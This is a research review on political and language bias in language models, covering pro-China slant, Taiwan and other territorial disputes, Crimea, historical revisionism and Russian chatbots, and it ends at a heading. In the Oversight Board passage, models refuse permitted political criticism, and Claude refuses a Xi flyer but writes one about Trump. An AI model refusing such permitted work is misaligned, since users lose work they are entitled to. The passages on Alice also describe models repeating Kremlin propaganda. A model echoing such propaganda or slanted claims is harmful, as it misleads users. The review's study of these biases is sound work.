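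That last result seems at odds with *Model Audit*, where DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers beat its English ones in only 59% of pairs, but pairwise comparisons don't measure the size of each difference. A model that changed sides completely on a few questions could have a win rate near 50% and still have a large difference in average lean between languages. The tests also used different DeepSeek models and questions.

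### The user's presumed location

A model may also treat simplified Chinese as a sign that the user is in mainland China and answer as it has learned to answer people there. To test this, Ozerov added a system prompt saying that a company in a particular country was using the model internally. Telling models that the company was in the United States generally reduced their pro-China lean. Some models also gave answers more favourable to China when told the company was in mainland China than when told it was in the United States.

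The amount of Chinese text in the training data can't by itself explain this difference, since only the stated country changed, not the question. So part of the language effect may come from models adapting to a presumed audience. They could have learned this in either stage of training, and the content of their answers to a mainland audience could still come from state media. The Llama 2 experiment shows only that training text can produce a language effect, and both causes may affect a commercial model.

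### Simplified and traditional Chinese

Translating a question between Chinese and English can change its meaning or tone, which weakens comparisons between the two languages. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing the same Chinese sentences in simplified characters, used mainly in mainland China, and traditional characters, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The model receives different symbols, but the grammar and meaning are identical.

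Seven American models answered each "Tell me about X" request ten times in each script. The subjects included 582 keywords that Chinese platforms had censored, the names of 500 political prisoners, and 65 political, religious and American topics. The controls were 491 random nouns with no political meaning.

In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in simplified Chinese described their language, food and festivals, and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han people. The answer in traditional Chinese described surveillance, concentration camps and genocide.

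To measure this across all the answers, Ahmed and colleagues trained a program to recognise "sanitised" text, meaning what remains after a state has censored or altered the rest. They trained it on articles from Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and from Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. When tested on news, it correctly classified 93% of articles from Chinese state media and 87% of articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, or 91% overall. The researchers also searched Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages that many developers use, for 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules, and found text from 325 of them.

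For four of the seven models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two versions of Gemini), the program labelled significantly more answers as sanitised in simplified Chinese than in traditional Chinese. Llama also showed a significant difference on the random nouns, so something other than censorship may have caused its result, which leaves three models with a clear result on this measure. The two Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with almost no sanitised answers in simplified Chinese but a substantial share in traditional Chinese.

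Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models show evidence of censorship bias, but they ran several tests on each model without correcting for the risk that some would be positive by chance. They also counted a significant difference in refusals in either direction as possible evidence. In total, the models refused more requests in traditional Chinese (9,835) than in simplified (7,850), mostly because of one Gemini model, and it isn't obvious why Chinese censorship would cause more refusals in traditional Chinese. The more convincing evidence is that answers in traditional Chinese were generally more opinionated, and that the differences appeared more often for sensitive subjects than for random nouns.

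When the researchers asked in English for an answer in one of the two scripts, the difference shrank for most models but did not disappear. This suggests that the language of the answer matters as well as the language of the question.

Ozerov found a similar but small difference between the scripts in the 2026 models, which gave slightly more pro-China answers in simplified Chinese. The difference was much larger with multiple-choice questions. Neither study can show whether the cause is sanitised training text or the model's inference about where the user lives, because the script also hints at the user's location.

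### The developer's part in the effect

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested whether favourable Chinese text is enough to make a model pro-China. If it is, a Chinese developer's model should lean that way straight after pretraining, so they compared seven open-weight models, four of them Chinese, before and after post-training. The models read short accounts of invented conflicts, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of choosing the first answer would cancel out.

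Preference was measured in log-odds, where zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. After pretraining, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored close to neutral in English (−0.15), even though its training text was largely Chinese. After post-training, it scored +2.91. Qwen also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, so it was not merely repeating claims about the real China.

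Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. The fourth Chinese model, from 01.AI, moved slightly against China. A pattern that holds for six out of seven models could easily be chance, and Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly pro-China. But when Qwen explained its reasoning before choosing, it picked China about as often as the other country, although the probabilities behind its choices still favoured China somewhat.

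Switching the scenarios to Chinese moved five of the seven finished models towards China, but on average the shift was not reliably larger than in the versions before post-training. The clearest case of a developer's own language mattering was the French company Mistral's model, whose score on France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French. However, in English the model gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers, so its English score is weak evidence of which country it would favour.

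These results weaken the idea that training text alone determines a model's stance, but they don't contradict the evidence about state media. Bladon and Bent deliberately left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. State media often covers China's leaders and institutions, the topics where Waight and colleagues found the highest rates of copied text, but it doesn't cover an imaginary aircraft. A model could therefore learn official phrases about the Communist Party in pretraining and a broader preference for its developer's country in post-training. Bladon and Bent also note that a multiple-choice test may fail to reveal a preference that a pretrained model already has. The models they tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones.

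### Refusals and slant

The developer may mainly determine whether a model answers, while the language mainly determines what it says, which would reconcile these findings. Some evidence supports this. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* found that changing the language affected refusals less than changing from an American to a Chinese model. Lim and Röttger measured the slant of texts that models did write and found a larger effect from language.

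The rule works less well when the same test covers both kinds of answer. On Lim and Röttger's China issues, the Chinese models refused 0.5% and 1.7% of English requests, about the same as the American models' 1.4% and 1.5%. In Chinese, the Chinese models' rates rose to 3.7% and 5.3%, while the American models' rates barely changed. The developer's country made a difference to refusals here only when the request was in Chinese, so language can matter for refusals too. This is weaker evidence than Pan and Xu's because refusals were rare, probably since the requests were for letters and reports on broad issues instead of facts about dissidents.

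In other cases, the developer matters more for slant. On the US issues, the gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the effect of language. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1 with GPT-4o, R1 gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the prompts, whether they asked in Chinese or English. R1 is an extreme case, since it also came first in Ozerov's ranking. A test that includes R1 will make the developer look more important than a test with milder Chinese models.

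The evidence suggests that on questions about Chinese politics, the language of the question has a large effect on American models and often an even larger one on Chinese models. On questions about the United States, the developer's country seems to matter more than language. Ranking the two factors overall doesn't make much sense, because the effect of language depends on who trained the model.

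The language of the question and the developer's country don't explain every difference in refusals. The Oversight Board tested ten models, most of them American, and varied the country that the user wanted to criticise. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of those about five freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where those restrictive laws don't apply.

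Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for political material about any country. An American model can refuse to criticise a foreign leader even when the US government does not require it to, and whether it does depends heavily on which company made it.

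## How do models answer on disputed territory and disputed history?

In many territorial disputes, each side has its own language, textbooks and sometimes AI developers. Researchers can ask several models who owns a place, in each claimant's language, and see which claim the answers support. They have measured this best for Taiwan. The People's Republic of China claims the island as a province but has never governed it. Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, has its own elected government and army, though only about a dozen countries have formal diplomatic relations with it.

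### Taiwan

Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, tested 17 models in February 2026 for *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*. He asked ten questions in English and in traditional Chinese, including "Is Taiwan a country?", "Who governs Taiwan?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?". By his standard, the six Chinese models passed an average of 1.5 questions out of ten in Chinese and 1.7 in English. The ten American models averaged 7.5 and 8.1. These are some of the individual scores:

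| Model | Developer's country | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | United States | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 7 | 7 |
| Grok 3 | United States | 5 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2 | China | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 5 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0 | 0 |

To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, and it could not be evasive. It failed automatically if it contained certain phrases that Beijing uses, such as "One China principle" or "inalienable part". An accurate answer that reports Beijing's claim without endorsing it, such as "Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing calls it an inalienable part of China", would therefore fail. Ko suggests that larger models may have lost points while trying to present both sides, which could explain why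 GPT-5.2 scored below the smaller GPT-4o Mini.

Ko considers Taiwan's sovereignty a fact, and parts of his case are easy to check. Beijing has never governed the island, and Taiwan has a president and a capital. Whether Taiwan is a country depends partly on whether a state needs recognition from other states. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about models that scored zero, since they failed even the questions about the president and the capital. The difference between a score of six and a score of eight may only reflect how often a model described Beijing's view.

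The evidence about language is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports "measurable language bias" in 15 of the 17 models, but the results table shows a difference between Chinese and English in only eight. Those differences were at most two questions, and none was statistically significant. Ko also scored the answers himself, with a second reviewer for ambiguous cases. His research assistant was an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models he tested. He used only traditional characters, and answers in simplified Chinese might have differed.

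CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about Taiwan as part of its test of how they describe other countries. It judged 81% of the 160 English answers significantly slanted. The rates were 97.5% for Qwen 3.5, 90% for DeepSeek V3.2, 87.5% for Kimi K2.5 and 50% for GLM-5. Questions about food and geography could also produce political statements. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" and then described the island's food as part of Chinese cuisine.

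Qwen's result is striking because Qwen seldom changed the subject to China when asked about other places. Its developer, Alibaba, seems to handle Taiwan separately from politics in general. Models also often failed questions about other countries' policies on Taiwan, at rates from 42% for GLM-5 to 86% for Qwen. The average failure rate on these questions was about 71% in English and 95% in Mandarin.

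The figures for Taiwan may be higher because the standard template asked about its "national" cuisine. A model trained to correct any suggestion that Taiwan is a country might answer a question about "Taiwanese food" normally. Such training would still be a political restriction, but it would affect fewer everyday questions than the 81% suggests.

Models may also pick up Beijing's wording from text not written as propaganda. Ko points out that the international standard for country codes lists Taiwan as a "Province of China", and that airline websites and company databases copy the label. He has not tested whether this affects models.

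### The same question in each claimant's language

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BorderLines, the first large test of how models answer questions about territorial disputes. The dataset is built from Wikipedia's list of disputes and covers 251 territories and 49 languages. For each territory, it has one multiple-choice question, written in English and in the languages of all the claimants. One question is whether Ceuta, a Spanish-run city on the North African coast, is a territory of Spain or Morocco.

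A territory's consistency score is the average over every pair of answers about it. A pair scores 100 if both answers name the same country and 0 if they differ. If a model answers "Spain" in English and Spanish but "Morocco" in Arabic, only one of the three pairs matches, so the score is 33. GPT-4 averaged 70.8 across all the territories, compared with 43.5 for random guessing. It averaged 65.6 on the territories that no single country controls.

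A model could score 100 for consistency by naming the same wrong country in every language, so a high score doesn't show that it is accurate or neutral. Li and colleagues therefore also measured whether a model favours the side whose language it is using. GPT-4 named the country in control 76.9% of the time when they asked in that country's language, and 63.2% when they asked in the other claimants' languages. They divide the difference by the second figure to get a bias score of about 22%, where zero would mean that the language made no difference.

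Telling GPT-4 to begin its answer "As a UN peacekeeper" reduced the bias score to about 10%, and telling it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country raised it to about 34%. The peacekeeper instruction didn't always help. Israel has controlled most of the Golan Heights since 1967 and annexed the territory in 1981, but most countries consider it Syrian. Without the instruction, GPT-4 chose Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, and noted that other countries recognise Syria's claim. The instruction changed its choice to Syria in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Across the territories that no single country controls, the instruction lowered consistency from 65.6 to 56.3.

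Later work with BorderLines found similar behaviour in GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) tested the model on the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim. It answered "Vietnam" in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and "China" in both Chinese scripts. When the researchers supplied documents in English, the Chinese answers changed to "Vietnam", although most of the documents took no side. Asking for citations to documents in the language of the question changed the English and Malay answers to "China" and the Tagalog answer to "the Philippines", so GPT-4o evidently had no settled position on the islands.

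*Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) tested a remedy in which the model weighs the opposing arguments in the documents before answering. This raised GPT-4o's two agreement scores by 15% and 19.6% compared with ordinary document retrieval. However, both scores rise when a model names the country that controls the territory, so the method made answers more uniform by getting the model to name that country more often.

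### Developers from countries with a claim

BorderLines mainly tests the effect of language. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) covers more developers. It tested nine models on 24 political issues, using three wordings of each question, and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Seven of the models were American, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

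| Dispute | Seven American models | DeepSeek (China) | Mistral 7B (France) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South China Sea | All against China's position | For China's position | Against China's position |
| Chinese rule in Tibet | Six against, Gemini for | For | For |
| Kuril Islands | All for Japan | For Russia | For Russia |
| Crimea | All for Ukraine | For Ukraine | For Russia |
| Aegean islands | All for Greece | For Greece | For Greece |
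| Kashmir | Six for India, one unclear | For India | For India |

DeepSeek differed most clearly from the American models in disputes involving China. It supported Beijing on Tibet, the South China Sea and artificial islands under every version of the prompt, including those with counterarguments. On Crimea, Kashmir and the Aegean, it took the same side as most of the American models. It supported Russia on the Kuril Islands, which Russia controls and Japan claims in part, but it reversed that answer under at least one wording of the question. Mistral 7B, a small, early model, changed its answer on 11 of the 24 issues when the wording changed, so it is poor evidence about French developers in general.

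The near-agreement on Kashmir also depends on wording. Eight models supported India over Pakistan, but only GPT-4o did so with all three wordings. For disputes between countries with different languages, 36.7% of the models' stances reversed when the question was asked in the other country's language. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claim in the Aegean when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

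Alali and colleagues conclude that models almost always take a side instead of remaining neutral. Their questions encouraged this, because many were about which side was "justified" and offered only two countries as answers. On the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, for instance, all nine models chose the Palestinian side, but this doesn't show how they would respond to someone who asked them to explain the conflict.

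A smaller study shows that the form of a question can affect whether a model takes a side. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tested models from four countries on East Asian disputes, in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. They asked for an open opinion, a historian's judgement, a true-or-false answer and a choice between two countries. Human raters sorted the answers by the side they took. The Korean model, Bllossom, gave neutral or unusable answers to 12 of its 16 open questions, but always picked a country when it had to choose between two.

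On the islets that South Korea controls as Dokdo and Japan claims as Takeshima, 12 of Bllossom's 16 answers supported South Korea and one supported Japan. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 were more evenly split on the islands that Japan administers as the Senkakus and China claims as the Diaoyus. Seven supported China, six supported Japan and three were neutral or unusable. None of its English answers supported China. Answers from the Japanese model, made by Rakuten, did not clearly favour Japan, while those from Meta's Llama 3 slightly favoured Japan on the Senkakus.

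A model therefore doesn't always support the claims of its developer's government. Qwen 1.5 predates China's current testing standard, and all the models except GPT-4 had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered each question only once, so a difference of one or two answers isn't meaningful, but Bllossom's result on Dokdo is too lopsided to dismiss.

### Crimea

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and still controls it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compared how state media in the two countries describe it. Russian outlets report that 96 to 97% of voters supported "reunification" in a referendum, and emphasise turnout and procedure. Ukrainian outlets describe an "illegitimate annexation" under pressure from the Russian military. Russian outlets give technical details and construction milestones for the bridge that links Crimea to Russia, while Ukrainian outlets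 say it leads to "illegally-annexed" territory.

In 2023, GPT-4's answer about who owns Crimea depended on the language of the question. In Russian, it named Russia and added that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian. In Ukrainian, it named Ukraine and added that the annexation was illegal. Both answers mentioned a fact that supports Ukraine, so a score based only on the country named would exaggerate the difference between them. When Li and colleagues added the UN peacekeeper instruction, GPT-4 named Ukraine in both languages.

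*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested three much newer American models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 112 languages. The models rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war. One pair was about whether Russia's historical ties or Ukraine's internationally recognised borders provide a legitimate basis for claiming Crimea. The overall score runs from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to +100 (fully pro-Russian).

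Averaged across all the statements, these models' position was pro-Ukrainian in every language. It was strongest in Ukrainian (−70) and weakest in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic (−27), with Russian at −45 and Mandarin at −43. Removing any one pair of statements left the ranking of countries almost unchanged.

Scores also tended to be less pro-Ukrainian in the languages of countries where the public views Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57) and of countries that gave Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text could explain this, but he did not trace any text into the models. Another possible cause is that the models are weaker in some languages. A model that understands Sango poorly might give more ratings near the middle of the scale, which would look like a move towards Russia. That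 explanation is less convincing for Russian and Mandarin, which these models handle well.

Models from other countries are harder to compare. For *Exploring the biases of large language models*, the Ukrainian data journalism site Texty asked 27 open-weight models 2,803 questions in English, each with four possible answers ranging from pro-Ukrainian to pro-Russian. According to Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine*, some models clearly identified Crimea as Ukrainian, while others avoided a direct answer or repeated Russian claims. The most pro-Russian model gave disinformation in nearly a third of its answers. Texty wrote the scale from a Ukrainian point of view, so a neutral description of Russian control could count as leaning pro-Russian.

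Crimea also affects the date chatbots give for the start of the Russia-Ukraine war. Russia Matters asked chatbots from several countries, and most of the Western and Russian ones gave 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion. Only the Ukrainian chatbot Lapathoniia gave 2014, which is Ukraine's official position. DeepSeek wrongly gave 2024 but added that the war's "roots trace to 2014". Every chatbot except Russia's Alice said Putin or Russia started the war.

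A model's maps can contradict its written answers about disputed territory. Ivan Dobrovolsky, a Ukrainian software engineer in California, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for maps of Europe, and all three showed Crimea as part of Russia. His opinion article in the Kyiv Independent, *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, traces this to Natural Earth, a free map database that many programming tools use. Natural Earth draws borders according to who controls the land, and it lists Russia as Crimea's sovereign.

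Dobrovolsky also searched web pages mentioning Crimea in C4, a large collection of training text. About 2.6% of them, or almost 900,000, placed it in Russia, for example in an address. Around 95% of these came from everyday sites such as hotels, bank directories and weather forecasts, so filtering out state media would remove few of them. He describes these pages as Russian contamination of the internet, but many might equally be an ordinary result of 12 years of Russian administration, since a hotel in Simferopol has to give a postal address.

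### Wars, atrocities and inventions

Disputes about history differ from disputes about ownership because evidence can often settle what happened, even when countries interpret the events differently. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) studied how models choose between such interpretations. They collected 109 events, each involving two of four countries: the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. The events include the First Opium War, in which Britain fought China, and the Korean War. For each event, they wrote a short neutral description and an account from the point of view of each of the two countries. The model had to choose one account, call both incorrect or call both equally correct.

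For events involving the United States and China, the models answered as follows when they didn't see which country each account represented:

| Model | American account | Chinese account | Both equally correct | Both incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |

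The models did not always favor their developers' countries. GigaChat, made by the Russian bank Sberbank, also chose the American account over the Soviet one 64% of the time. Llama's answers were closer to those of Qwen, a Chinese model, than to those of GPT-4o-mini, which is American like Llama.

Naming the country behind each account greatly changed some models' answers. GigaChat chose the American side 14% of the time, down from 71%, and called the accounts equally correct 62% of the time. With the names swapped, so that the American account carried China's label, Llama rejected both accounts in 76% of cases and Qwen in 67%. The models were therefore responding to whether the country matched the account, not just to a favourite country's name. Telling the models to be unbiased had little effect, but telling them to answer as "a Chinese patriot" made all four choose China's side at least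 93% of the time.

These percentages come from only 14 events, with three answers to each. Salnikov and colleagues also used language models to draft some of the accounts, which they then edited, so one side's version may simply have been better written. For the Korean War, the dataset pairs the United States with the Soviet Union, so models could not choose between North and South Korea.

Atrocities require a different test, because a model that calls two accounts equally correct may be treating a documented massacre as a matter of opinion. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, including wars, genocides and colonial rule. Each event has a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist one promoted by a government or political movement. The researchers asked models for eleven kinds of text, such as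 a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post, and used three models to judge which account each text was closer to.

When requests were neutral, the share of texts that were not closer to the factual account ranged from 11% for xAI's Grok-3-mini to 32% for Mistral 7B. It was 12% for GPT-4.1-mini, 14% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and 21% for a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The models differed in size and age as well as origin, so these figures can't be used to rank countries. The rate was 23% for events in Britain, 12% for Russia and 11% for Germany, so the errors did not fall mainly on authoritarian states' histories.

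Models endorsed the revisionist account outright in at most about 4% of the failures. Far more often, they presented both accounts as equally valid, or left out or softened the worst facts, for example by describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". Social media posts and museum labels had more of these problems than textbooks and fact-checks. When users asked directly for the revisionist version, every model complied at least 80% of the time, so for these requests the user's instructions made much more difference than the model's national origin.

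No professional historians helped compile the dataset, and its events and sources reflect the researchers' knowledge and mostly English-language scholarship. The judges matched the majority of five human raters 86% of the time, but this was tested on only 30 texts.

The wartime "comfort women" issue concerns Korean women whom Japan's military forced into sexual slavery. In Kim and Kim's test, nine of Bllossom's 16 answers supported the Korean position and three the Japanese one. Eight of Qwen's answers supported the Korean position and five the Japanese one, although China has similar grievances about the war. The models were small and the questions forced them to choose a side, but Qwen's five answers for Japan still show the danger of asking a model to pick a country when the subject is a documented crime.

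In less painful disputes, a model's answers can differ more subtly between languages, acknowledging the disagreement but mentioning different people. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven Chinese, American and French models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages. Only 4.6% of the answers presented one person as the undisputed inventor. But the models mentioned Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours as the inventor of radio, in 85% of answers in Russian and about half of those in other languages. They mentioned Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, 19 percentage points more often in Chinese.

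Guglielmo Marconi and Alexander Graham Bell appeared in nearly every answer regardless of language. Overall, asking in the language of a claimant's country raised the odds that an answer mentioned that claimant by about 80%, after adjusting for answer length and other factors. The models tested were current in June 2026, so the effect of language on answers about national history persists in newer models than those most of these studies tested.

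### What counts as a neutral answer?

Researchers disagree about what to do with an answer that presents both sides. The same paragraph could pass one test and fail another:

| Test | Treatment of a two-sided answer |
|---|---|
| *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* | Fails if it contains a listed phrase or doesn't acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty |
| Li and colleagues | Not an option, because the model must choose a country |
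| Kim and Kim | Counts as neutral, in the same category as refusals and irrelevant answers |
| Salnikov and colleagues | Counts as neutral if the model calls both accounts equally correct |
| Ortu and colleagues | Counts as a failure if it treats revisionism as equally valid |

One way to define neutrality is to follow the United Nations. This gives a fairly clear answer on Crimea, since the General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to affirm Ukraine's territorial integrity in March 2014. It also gives one on the Golan Heights, where the Security Council declared Israel's annexation void in 1981. But the UN has never decided who owns Dokdo or the Senkakus, and the vote on Kashmir's future that the Security Council called for in 1948 has never been held. On Taiwan, a 1971 resolution gave China's UN seat to the People's Republic without mentioning the island's status, and governments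 still disagree about what it implies.

Another approach is to report who controls the territory, which is usually easier to check but rewards conquest. Ko relies on this approach when he argues that Beijing has never governed Taiwan, whereas Dobrovolsky objects to Natural Earth's use of it for Crimea. A model that describes Crimea as Ukrainian and Taiwan as a country follows international recognition in one case and control in the other. Someone could defend both answers with a further principle, such as a people's right to choose its government, but that is a political judgement too.

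The most defensible answer to an open question about disputed territory is probably to state separately who governs the place, who claims it and which countries recognise each claim. These are all facts, and the model can attribute arguments about who ought to own the place to those who make them. For Crimea, the model would say that Russia has controlled the peninsula since 2014, that Ukraine claims it, and that most countries recognise it as Ukrainian. The model still answers the question, and it doesn't have to treat the claims as equally strong. This approach is less useful when the user wants a single word or a coloured map, although a map can mark a border as disputed.

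Reporting every claim works badly for questions about whether an atrocity occurred. A model can describe how a government denies a massacre and still state that the massacre happened. Someone has to decide which disagreements are open and which are denials of established fact, and governments will contest that decision. For the same reason, a test that accepts only one answer can mark a model wrong on a question that is in dispute. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which measures how many facts a model knows, identifies this problem in its own data. The database it draws on lists Loaita Cay, one of the Spratlys, under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it.

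Rules about place names can also build a national position into the scoring. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (2026) describes a Korean dataset whose judge must check that any answer mentioning "Takeshima" also uses "Dokdo", and that "Sea of Japan" appears together with "East Sea". The instructions don't require the Japanese name beside the Korean one, so an answer that used only "Dokdo" would pass this check and one that used only "Takeshima" would fail, even if both correctly stated that South Korea controls the islets and Japan claims them.

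## What stances do Russian and Gulf models take?

Russia and the Gulf states have broad speech laws but don't test chatbots before launch the way China does, so developers there have to guess which answers will cause trouble. Russian chatbots have refused many questions about the war in Ukraine and Russian politics, and the most popular one has answered others with the Kremlin's account. There is much less evidence about Gulf models, and many of the claims about their values come from their developers.

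### Yandex and Sber

Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine and develops the YandexGPT models and the assistant Alice (Alisa in Russian). *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024. Sber, the state-controlled bank formerly called Sberbank, makes GigaChat.

Yandex's Alice had a 67% share of Russian AI users in early 2026, ahead of DeepSeek with 29% and ChatGPT with 7%, according to www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026). The shares add up to more than 100%, evidently because some people use several models. The Kremlin official Boris Rapoport nevertheless estimated in December 2026 that more than half of Russian users rely on foreign models. He wanted the state to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly, according to Meduza's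 *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026). A new law has already added Russia's "spiritual and moral values" to the rules for AI.

Officials have also complained about chatbots that say too little. In May 2024, former president Dmitry Medvedev called Yandex's chatbot Alice a "terrible coward." Later that month, Valery Fadeyev, the head of the presidential Human Rights Council, objected that Alice would not discuss the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk, two Ukrainian regions that Russia claims, and avoided questions about Bucha, where Russian troops killed Ukrainian civilians in 2022. He said ChatGPT at least gave both sides. Yandex's head of AI development, Alexander Kraynov, hinted in reply that a "wrong" answer could lead to criminal prosecution, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024).

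Sber advertises its models' values to foreign customers. Its executive Alexander Vedyakhin offered "sovereign models" to friendly states and conceded that they would initially be less clever than some rivals. But he said such a model "will correspond to traditional values", according to *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains but Excels at Traditional Values*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. This sales pitch doesn't show how Sber's GigaChat answers.

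### Refusals and omissions

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 14 models avoid political subjects. It reuses the descriptions of political figures that Buyl and colleagues collected, but keeps only those of 2,371 people directly involved in politics, such as politicians, activists, diplomats and soldiers. This gave 156,486 responses in six languages.

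The researchers call a refusal "hard censorship" and divide refusals into three types. An error refusal is an error message from the service. A canned refusal is a fixed text used for many different questions. Both probably come from a filter outside the model. The model writes a generated refusal itself, in varying words, so this type more likely comes from training.

Refusals made up 3.3% of all responses, but GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian. Respublica's *Censored AI*, a strongly anti-Kremlin article, puts YandexGPT's refusal rate in Russian at 27%. Both models gave canned refusals, and they refused most often when the person they were asked about was born in Russia. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page.

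People born in Russia include both officials and their opponents, so the rates don't show whether the models protect President Putin, avoid his critics or avoid Russian politics altogether. American products can be cautious about Russian politics too. Google's former chatbot Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian.

Some models from other countries also avoid domestic politics. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often about Chinese figures, and Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. But only the two Russian models clearly refused more often in their developers' main language.

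"Soft censorship" means leaving out something important. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model failed to mention an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as involvement in war crimes or a contribution to human rights. YandexGPT had a relatively high omission rate, but so did Claude and Baidu's model, and all three wrote shorter answers than average. The models used to decide which facts should be mentioned were also mostly Western. The omissions are therefore weaker evidence than the refusals, although some refusals may mean only that the model didn't recognise the person.

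### The war in three languages

In January 2026 the Policy Genome project published an audit of how chatbots answer questions about the war in Ukraine. The project's founder, Ihor Samokhodskyi, asked Alice, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions covered who provoked the war, whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre and whether secret bioweapon laboratories existed in Ukraine, among other topics. Two evaluators scored the 126 responses, according to Respublica.

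*The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports that in Russian, Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of seven answers (86%) and never refused. In English, it refused six of the same seven questions. In Ukrainian, it mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers. Samokhodskyi describes some of the Russian answers in his opinion article *I tested Russia's AI*. Alice blamed Ukraine and the West for starting the war, called the Bucha massacre staged and agreed that Kyiv had a Nazi government.

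DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but two of its seven Russian answers used Kremlin terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion. The four American chatbots answered 86 to 95% of questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda, but in 5 to 19% of cases they treated an established fact as a matter of perspective. Since 86% and 19% add up to more than 100%, some answers must have counted as both correct and falsely balanced. One question was who "provoked" the war, which invites more discussion of causes than asking who invaded.

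Seven questions are too few to estimate how often Alice repeats propaganda in general, especially since Samokhodskyi chose them because they match known Russian disinformation. The difference between languages is much harder to dismiss, because a model that was wrong about Ukraine by accident would not refuse six questions in English and answer all seven in Russian.

Samokhodskyi calls Alice an "information weapon" and its censorship deliberate, but his own description of the method, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says the audit does not aim "to prove intent or infer causality". That narrower reading fits the evidence better. The results are out of date for current users because Yandex replaced the language, search and image-reading models behind Alice in June 2026, according to CNews' *Большое обновление «Алисы AI»* (2026).

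### Filter or model?

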